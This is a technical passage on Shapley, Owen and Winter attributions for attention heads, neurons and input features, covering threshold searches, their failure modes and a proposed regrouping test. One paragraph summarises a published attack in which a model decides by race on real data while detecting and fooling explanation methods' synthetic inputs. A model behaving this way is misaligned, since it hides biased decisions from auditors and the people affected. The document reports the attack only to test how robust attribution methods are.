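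Harmful heads are common enough for this to matter. In *Can Capability Enhancement be Localized?*, Nguyen, Bair and Kolter (2026) looked for sets of up to three heads whose removal improves a language model. They found one for every combination of three models and four tasks, and confirmed the gains on held-out examples. Most gains were between one and three points, but the arithmetic accuracy of SmolLM3, a three-billion-parameter model, rose from 70.4% to 83.5%. They also proved that when a toy model is trained on two tasks that need the same feature in different ways, training can put the conflicting feature into one head. Removing that head helps one task and harms the other. A layer can therefore look unimportant on one task because it contains a head that the model needs for another.

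Khan, P and Shaik (2026), in *Deneb-Vritra*, describe a case where a search by layers would probably have missed an important layer. They studied a text encoder with 28 layers of 16 heads that chooses between answer options, each with a short name and a description. When they moved the names onto the wrong descriptions, the model followed the name on 66.9% of 320 questions. When they stopped the tokens that score the options from attending to the names, in layer 16 alone, this rate fell by 41.2 points. Yet when they ablated all the heads of one layer at a time, the rate fell by five points or more only for layers 0, 2, 10, 11, 12 and 15, so a search with a five-point threshold would have rejected layer 16.

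The likely reason is that layer 16 reads the descriptions as well as the names, and the two have opposite effects. When heads were tested individually, layer 16 was among the five layers with the largest total effect in favour of the name and among the three with the largest total effect against it. This is not quite a comparison between a layer and its own heads, because blocking attention to names is a narrower intervention than ablating a head. If single heads read both names and descriptions, splitting the layer into heads would not fully separate the two effects either.

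One remedy is to rank groups by the sum of their members' absolute effects instead of their signed effects. For GPT-2 small, this means removing each of the 144 heads in turn from the intact network and adding up the absolute changes in each layer, which takes 145 runs including one of the intact network. The layer in the example then scores 0.6 instead of 0. But noise also raises these scores. If each measured change has a random error with a standard deviation of 0.02, a layer of 12 heads that do nothing scores about 0.19, so the threshold has to allow for noise.

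The search is meant to avoid testing every neuron individually. Switching off a random half of the group several times, with a coin toss for each neuron, takes fewer tests. Each attempt has a 1/2 chance of separating the helpful component from the harmful one, so all five of five attempts fail only about 3% of the time. If the group has many small effects in both directions, the changes are less clear-cut, but the effects are still unlikely to cancel in every random half.

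### Duplicates in different layers

If A1, A2 and B from the three-head example are in three different layers, the layers have the same Shapley values as the heads, 1/6, 1/6 and 2/3, so a threshold of 0.2 rejects both A heads. With ten duplicate A heads in ten layers, each has a Shapley value of only 1/110, or about 0.009, which would be hard to distinguish from noise.

Lowering the threshold doesn't solve the problem, because A1 adds something only when B is on and A2 is off. Even if the search opens A1's layer, keeping the other layers all on or all off would miss that case.

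In Khan and colleagues' encoder, the effect is also spread out. Blocking attention to the names in layers 14 to 17 together reduced the rate of following the name from 66.9% to 16.2%, and blocking it in any single layer had a smaller effect. Ablating any one head changed the rate by at most 8.8 points, so a search for heads with an effect of at least ten points would have found none. Khan and colleagues describe the reading of the names as redundant, though many small contributions that add up could produce much the same pattern.

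A group can also pass when none of its members does. In *Weight Patching* (2026), removing a fairly small set of neurons early in the computation could make a language model's ability to follow instructions collapse, although no single neuron was responsible. If a score of 1 requires all 100 neurons in a group, each has a Shapley value of only 0.01. It then makes sense to report the smallest group that passed instead of an empty list.

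Finding spread duplicates requires varying which outside components are on. If each outside layer is on with probability 0.9, the chance that B is on and A2 is off is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09, so a 95% chance of seeing this case at least once requires 32 random settings. With a probability of 1/2, 11 settings would be enough, but the network may not work at all with half the layers off. The threshold should apply to the largest change over the settings, or to their spread, because averaging would shrink A1's contribution to 0.09.

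### A missing partner

The last failure can happen even with noiseless values and a well-chosen threshold. With the groups {A1, A2} and {B} and a threshold of 0, each group is worth 1/2 in the first game, so both pass. B goes on the list because it is already a single head. The search then splits {A1, A2} into single heads and keeps everything outside the group off, as h-Shap does. Without B, all four combinations of A1 and A2 score 0, so the search rejects both and lists B as the only head that matters.

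If B stays on instead, either head in A is enough for a score of 1. Each is then worth 1/2 in the inner game, and the search finds all three heads.

| Method, with groups {A1, A2} and {B} | A1 | A2 | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search with outside heads off | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Search with outside heads on | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Owen value | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| Shapley value (ignores the groups) | 1/6 | 1/6 | 2/3 |

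Keeping the components outside a group switched on is not always better. With the groups {A1, B} and {A2}, A1 gets 0 in the inner game when A2 is on and 1/2 when A2 is off.

Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) describe the same trade-off for connections between components in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*. Switching connections off in a working run finds those that work only in combination but can miss duplicates, while restoring connections in a corrupted run finds duplicates but can miss those that work only in combination. They ran both tests in parallel on three tasks in GPT-2 small. Removing the resulting circuits damaged performance more than removing circuits of the same size found only by switching connections off, which suggests the combined search missed fewer duplicates. On the name task, the duplicate connections came almost entirely from heads with the same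 function. The circuits were no better at reproducing the model's behaviour by themselves, since one copy of a duplicate is enough for that.

A search can do the equivalent by evaluating each inner game twice, once with all outside components on and once with all of them off, and searching inside any group that passes in either case. This finds A1 under both groupings of the three heads, but not when A1, A2 and B are in separate layers.

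### What the remedies cost

The figures below are for the search over GPT-2 small's heads, which takes 176 runs without any remedy.

| Remedy | What it finds | Extra runs |
|---|---|---|
| Play inner games with the outside all on and all off | Heads with a missing partner | 168 |
| Play inner games under 32 random outside settings | Duplicates in different layers | 5,208 |
| Test every head alone and add absolute effects | Heads that cancel | 145 |
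| Switch off five random halves of each layer | Heads that cancel | 60 |
| Fully open five rejected layers at random | Rejected layers with important heads | 280 |

Even with the most computationally demanding of these, the search takes less than a tenth of the computation needed for exact Winter values on the same tree. The last one is useful because it does not require guessing in advance what went wrong. If three of ten rejected layers contain important heads, opening five at random has a 92% chance of including at least one of them. Opening only three has a 71% chance, so finding nothing in a small sample is weak evidence that the rejected layers contain no important heads. The sample is also limited by what the games played inside the opened layers can detect. They will reveal heads that cancel each other, but they detect duplicates spread across layers only if the settings outside the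 layer vary too.

One can also search without a hierarchy. In *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models*, Bair, Xu and colleagues (2026) switched off random sets of heads across all layers, then fitted a regression that explains the resulting scores with as few heads as possible. If k of N heads matter, the number of runs needed grows roughly with k × log(N/k). The method needed up to 50 times fewer runs than testing heads one by one. Removing as few as five of the heads it found reduced performance on the relevant task by up to 60%.

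Because the random sets cut across layers, a helpful head cannot mask a harmful one in the same layer. But the regression assumes that the effects of separate heads roughly add up, so duplicate heads remain a problem. If each head is off 10% of the time, removing A1 changes the score only when A2 is off and B is on, which happens 9% of the time.

### A short list is not a division of credit

A threshold search identifies components that deserve a closer look. Its equal weights are Shapley values only under h-Shap's assumption, which the three-head network does not satisfy, and the result omits the credit of rejected groups. The listed components also may not be sufficient on their own. Bair and colleagues found that their heads were necessary but not sufficient, since the models did poorly with most of the other heads turned off.

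*From Points to Coalitions* (2025) values training examples instead of components. It also works from large clusters down to small ones, but it divides each cluster's credit among its members at every level and rejects none of them. The final values add up to the total, apart from a sampling error that can grow with the number of levels.

A search over components can be the first step towards such a division. The analyst can calculate the exact layer totals, sample Owen values only for heads in the layers that the search opened, and leave the other layers' credit undivided. If the opened layers account for 0.5 of a total of 1, a reader can see that the other half has not been divided among heads. As with clusters found from data, the analyst should compute the values on different prompts from those used in the search.

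## Testing whether an attribution survives regrouping

Regrouping the three heads can move a head's credit from 1/4 to 0 while every coalition score stays the same. How often this happens in practice has to be measured, and the available evidence covers only inputs. Two studies compare different ways of grouping an image's pixels, and two compare grouped with ungrouped values for tabular data. All four hold the model fixed. No one appears to have run such a comparison on heads, neurons or layers, but the problems in these studies suggest how to design one.

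### Two trees over the same images

SHAP's PartitionExplainer groups an image's pixels into a tree by repeatedly cutting rectangles in half. In the cleanest comparison, Rashid and colleagues replaced this tree with one that merges neighbouring regions, starting with those that are small, compact and similar in colour. Both trees used the same rule for sharing credit and the same budgets of 100, 500 or 1,000 model runs. The seven experiments used between 274 and 621 images each, on tasks such as recognising objects, locating eyeglasses in portraits and finding defects in hazelnuts.

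Two of the four measures track how quickly the model's score rises as pixels are added in order of credit and how quickly it falls as they are removed in that order. The other two measure how well the most credited pixels overlap with an outline that people drew around the object. Averaged over the experiments, the colour-based tree did better than the grid on all four measures. With ResNet50, a standard image classifier, however, the grid was slightly better when adding pixels and worse when removing them. With an object detector, the colour-based tree did better on most measures but not all.

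One of the seven experiments used an artificial model whose score is the fraction of the object's pixels that are visible. Rashid and colleagues consider this the fairest test, because the outline is correct by construction. But each pixel of the object adds the same amount to every coalition, so there are no interactions and the exact values are identical under every tree. The colour-based tree still scored best at every budget. The difference can only come from stopping early, when the method spreads a region's remaining credit equally over its pixels. A 224 by 224 image has 50,176 pixels, but 1,000 runs allow only about 500 splits. If a leftover rectangle straddles the object's edge, some of its credit goes to the background. This is less of a problem for regions that follow colour edges.

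This experiment measures how fast each tree approaches the same answer. In the experiments with real classifiers, both early stopping and interactions could contribute to the gap, and the study does not separate their effects. Comparing two groupings of attention heads at a fixed budget would raise the same difficulty.

### Human outlines as a yardstick

An attribution is faithful if it reflects what the model uses. Suppose a classifier recognises ships by the water around them. A faithful map would highlight the water and overlap poorly with an outline of the ship. A program that traced the ship without running the classifier would get a perfect overlap score.

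Human outlines tend to follow colour edges, and so does one of these two trees, which gives it an advantage whatever the classifier does. Rashid and colleagues argue that a model's possible reliance on partial details or weak correlations does not bias the comparison, because every method faces the same conditions, but that isn't quite right when only one tree has this advantage. In another test, on 100 images, they dropped colour from the rule for merging regions and kept the same classifier. The average overlap fell by 12.6% and the best overlap by 24.4%.

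They also asked 20 graduate students to rank four kinds of map for four images each. The colour-based tree came first in 51% of the 80 rankings and the grid in 6%. In later discussions, the students said they preferred the tree's maps because they were crisp and had little noise. The students had no way of knowing which pixels the classifier relied on, so their preference is a good reason to use these maps in a presentation but isn't evidence that the maps are accurate.

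Adding and removing pixels is a better test because it depends on the classifier, but it uses only the order of the credits, not their size. In the three-head example, B ranks first under every grouping. Adding B first leaves the score at 0, and adding either A head next raises it to 1. Removing B first drops the score to 0. All the groupings therefore get the same result on this test, even though A2's credit can be 0, 1/6 or 1/4.

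For components, the nearest equivalent of a human outline is a published circuit with labelled roles. Values grouped by role may well agree with the published labels better than values grouped by layer, but this would be weak evidence because the role grouping already uses those labels.

### A condition that does not choose the groups

Zhou and colleagues compared versions of SHAP on images with no groups, a grid, small patches of nearby pixels with similar colours, and their own segments. They judged these versions by eye, using maps for six images. Their numerical results compare whole methods, so they do not isolate the effect of the segments. On a dataset with 50 object categories, their method overlapped better with the objects' outlines than ungrouped SHAP did (0.338 against 0.278), but was worse at matching the boxes drawn around the objects (0.471 against 0.615). They also list a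 measure based on how the model's prediction changes when parts of the image are altered, but leave it out of their results table.

Their main theoretical claim is that a valid hierarchy needs the "positive T-property", the earlier condition that no rejected segment may contain an accepted one. A grid can violate this when a rectangle around a dog's face is accepted but the larger rectangle containing it is rejected because it includes too much clutter.

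The condition matters for a search that discards failing groups, but exact Owen and Winter values exist whether or not it holds. It also doesn't determine which groups to use. In the three-head example, switching on another head never lowers the score, so no set that scores 0 contains a set that scores 1. Every grouping therefore satisfies the condition, including groupings that give A2 different values.

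Zhou and colleagues also tested their method on census data with 14 features for 48,842 people. They drew one graph of the correlations between features and another of the correlations between attributions, and found that the two matched better with their method than with SHAP. This comparison has the same weakness as the outlines, because a model may use only one of two correlated columns, and a faithful attribution would then credit only that one.

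### Grouped and ungrouped values for tables

Fulop compared Winter values with exact Shapley values for a house-price model with eight features. Across 100 districts, the two were close for most predictions, both with a feature hierarchy based on correlations and with hierarchies chosen by hand. Fulop shows this in plots but doesn't report the average distance. As with SHAP's demo on the same data, the values are probably close because the model has few strong interactions among three or more features, so the result is weak evidence about models that have many.

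A second dataset, from the video game League of Legends, had 67 features and more than 180,000 matches. Exact Shapley values were infeasible to compute, so Fulop used approximations for 20 matches. The binary tree gave many features a small amount of credit, while a hand-made hierarchy gave more varied values. Without exact values for comparison, it is impossible to tell how much of the difference comes from the grouping and how much from the approximation.

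In Fulop's last experiment, the correct attribution is known. The experiment repeats an attack that Slack and colleagues published in 2020, in which a model decides by race alone on real data but gives unbiased predictions on inputs it classifies as artificial, such as those an explanation method creates. The data were the criminal histories of defendants in Florida and 1,000 German loan applications. On the Florida data, SHAP's sampling method for ungrouped values did not reveal the bias and attributed the decisions to several other features. Winter values on a binary tree revealed the importance of race, but also gave large values to irrelevant features. With a hand-made hierarchy, race stood out and the irrelevant features received smaller values. Results on the German data were similar.

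This is better evidence than overlap with an outline, because Fulop knew which feature the model used. But it does not show that grouped values are safe in general. Slack and colleagues designed their attack for the ungrouped method, and grouping changes which artificial inputs the model receives. An attacker who knew the groups could train the model to recognise those inputs instead. Fulop says the result does not guarantee protection against other attacks.

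In *Explainable Federated Learning for U.S. State-Level Financial Distress Modeling*, Carta, Spadea and Seneviratne (2025) compared SHAP values with Owen values on a survey of more than 25,000 Americans. Their neural network used 11 features to predict whether a debt collector had contacted someone in the past year. One survey variable combined gender and age, with answers such as "male, 25–34". The researchers entered this variable twice, once grouped by gender and once by age. The two copies had different SHAP values, but their Owen values were equal, at about 0.5 each. Carta and colleagues conclude that Owen values suit this kind of data better, since both copies carry the same information.

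Equal credit is not necessarily more accurate, however. A network can learn to use mostly one copy, and then the unequal values are the faithful ones. Symmetry does not explain the result either, because copies that added the same amount to every coalition would also have had equal exact Shapley values.

In the same study, the importance of annual income did not hold up when the method changed. Income had an average SHAP value of about 0.16, the highest after the gender and age variable, but the Owen value analysis lists it among the features with minimal predictive value. The study's summary still lists income among the most influential predictors under both methods. A table showing which claims held under each method would have exposed the conflict.

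### A regrouping test for components

The procedure proposed below follows from the theory of the Owen value, but no one appears to have tried it on a network.

1. Fix the game: the components, the kind of ablation, the score and the prompts. Write down the groupings and the claims to test.
2. Calculate every component's value without groups, with layers as groups and with roles as groups. Repeat the calculation with random groups of the same sizes as the layers, and again with random groups of the same sizes as the roles.
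3. Estimate how much the values would vary from sampling alone.
4. List the components whose sign or rank changes by more than that.
5. Trace each change to the interactions responsible.
6. Remove the components involved, separately and together, on prompts that played no part in the earlier steps.

The test is consistent with the warning from Naudot and colleagues about comparing scores across groupings, as long as nobody interprets a higher score as greater usefulness. It uses the differences between scores only to find which claims depend on the groups.

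**Random groups.** These show how far credit moves when the groups mean nothing. A convenient measure for any grouping is

Moved credit = 1/2 × Σ |Ow(i) − φ(i)|

where the sum runs over all components. Owen and Shapley values have the same total, so the gains equal the losses, and half the sum is the amount that changes hands. If layers move more credit than every one of 20 random groupings of the same sizes, the probability of this happening by chance is 1 in 21.

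The random groupings can also be used to check the code, because their Owen values should average to the ungrouped values. López and Saboya (2009), in *On the relationship between Shapley and Owen values*, show that this holds even if all the groupings have the same group sizes. According to *The Shapley Value, the Owen Value, and the Veil of Ignorance* (2009), similar extensions of the Banzhaf value lack this kind of property, so the check doesn't work for them.

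**Sampling error.** In the three-head example, A1's value rises by 0.083 when it shares a group with A2. If each value is estimated from 100 sampled orders, the standard error of this difference is 0.057, so the change could easily be noise. With 1,000 orders each, the standard error falls to 0.018 and the change is clear.

Two standard errors is too loose a threshold for a network with 144 heads, because about seven heads would exceed it even if grouping had no effect. Requiring 3.6 standard errors keeps the chance of any false alarm at about 5%. Calculating the ungrouped values twice with different random orders shows how many ranks change without regrouping, since heads with nearly equal values will swap places. All the groupings should use the same prompts. Resampling those prompts and recalculating each difference then shows whether the difference depends on a few prompts.

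**Changes of sign.** Naudot and colleagues prove that if adding a component always raises the score, the sign of its Owen value matches the effect of removing it, so the sign cannot depend on the groups. The sign can change only if the component raises the score in some coalitions and lowers it in others. Suppose head C lowers the score by 0.3 when heads D and E are both on, and raises it by 0.2 otherwise. Its own dividend is 0.2 and that of the three heads together is −0.5. C's value is about 0.03 without groups, 0.075 if it shares a group with D, and −0.05 if D and E form a group without it. Whether C's value marks it as harmful therefore depends on the grouping, but C lowers the score when D and E are both on, however the heads are grouped.

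When regrouping changes an attribution, the interactions that could be responsible are those among three or more components spread unevenly over the groups. With a score for every coalition, one can calculate how much each interaction's dividend contributes to the change and sort the contributions by size. Otherwise, one has to test likely sets of components directly. The dividend of three heads combines eight scores, so if the errors in the scores are independent, its error is about 2.8 times that of a single score.

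Removing components can confirm an interaction, but it cannot show which grouping is right, because the score after any removal is the score of the coalition that remains, and that score is the same however the components are grouped.

For GPT-2 small's heads, the procedure computes 43 sets of values: three main sets and 40 from random groupings, 20 for each of the two choices of group sizes. With 1,000 orders per set, this takes about 6.1 million runs per prompt, or about two days for 30 prompts on hardware that processes 1,000 prompts a second. The ten heads that Aghilar and colleagues studied need much less computation, because their 1,024 coalition scores determine the exact values for all 115,975 possible groupings.

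### Regrouping the three heads

In this example, the three heads are in a 12-layer network, with A1 in layer 4, A2 in layer 6 and B in layer 8, so each head is alone in its layer. The table includes groupings by layer, by role and by four-layer stage. The stage grouping puts A2 and B together because both are in layers 5 to 8.

| Grouping | Groups | A1 | A2 | B | Moved credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
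| None | none | 1/6 | 1/6 | 2/3 | 0 |
| By layer | {A1}, {A2}, {B} | 1/6 | 1/6 | 2/3 | 0 |
| By role | {A1, A2}, {B} | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/6 |
| By stage of four layers | {A1}, {A2, B} | 0 | 1/4 | 3/4 | 1/6 |
| Random pair and single, average | all three possibilities | 1/6 | 1/6 | 2/3 | 1/6 |

With so few heads, the random groupings cannot show that grouping by role or stage is special, because pairing any two heads shifts the same amount of credit. The useful result is the list of claims that hold under each grouping.

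| Claim | None or by layer | By role | By stage | How to report it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B receives more than either A head | yes | yes | yes | Holds under every grouping |
| B receives at least half of the credit | yes | yes | yes | Holds under every grouping |
| A1 and A2 receive equal credit | yes | yes | no | Depends on the groups |
| A1 and A2 together receive as much as B | no | yes | no | Holds only by role |
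| A1 receives nothing | no | no | yes | Holds only by stage |

"Every grouping" is literally true for the first two claims. Three heads can be grouped in only five ways. The two missing from the table are {A1, B} with A2 alone, where B receives 3/4, and all three heads in one group, which gives the Shapley values. For a larger network, the phrase should be "every grouping tested", followed by a list of those groupings.

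The attributions change only because the groupings split the three heads' joint dividend of −1 differently. This dividend corrects for the redundancy of A1 and A2. If this explanation is right, removing A1 or A2 alone on new prompts will leave the score at 1, and removing both will bring it to 0. If the tests confirm this, the finding to report is that A1 and A2 can replace each other, which is true under any grouping and more informative than "A1 contributes nothing".

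To judge such a table, a reader also needs the four choices that define the game, the rule for sharing credit, the number of sampled orders and the standard errors. The table should always include the ungrouped values as a common reference for people who prefer different groups.

### Choosing groups after seeing the results

An analyst who is free to choose the groups has a lot of control over the result. If a network scores 1 when all ten of its heads are on and 0 otherwise, the Shapley value gives each head 1/10. The Owen value gives a head 1/2 if it is alone and the other nine form a group. If the head instead shares a group with four others and the remaining five are each alone, it receives 1/6 × 1/5 = 1/30. Its share can therefore range from 1/30 to 1/2 depending on the grouping, although all ten heads are equally necessary.

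Someone who tries several groupings and keeps the one that "makes sense" will tend, even without being dishonest, to keep the one that agrees with what they already believed about the network. Methods that build the groups from the model's own scores carry a similar risk. Zhou and colleagues merge neighbouring segments that have similar scores when shown alone, then divide credit among those segments for the same image. Rashid and colleagues build their tree from colours before the classifier has run, so its scores affect only which regions the method splits first, not which regions belong together. Merging by individual scores would not help with the three heads, because each scores 0 alone and every pair looks equally suitable.

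The standard solution is to take the groups from the architecture, since layers exist before anyone measures a coalition. This prevents the analyst from choosing groups to fit the results, as long as they commit to the groups first.

Restricting the choice to architectural groupings still leaves considerable freedom, because layers, stages, and separate attention and MLP parts all qualify. In the example above, stages of four layers give A1 no credit. Stages of three layers put A1 and A2 together in layers 4 to 6 and B in the next stage, which gives A1 1/4. These are the lowest and highest values A1 can have under any grouping, and nothing in the architecture favours four layers over three.

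Committing to stages of four before running the model keeps an analyst from cherry-picking the grouping, but it doesn't replace the regrouping test, because "A1 contributes nothing" still depends on where the boundaries happen to fall. Groupings chosen later can still be worth reporting if they are labelled as such, tested on new prompts and accompanied by the number of other groupings tried.
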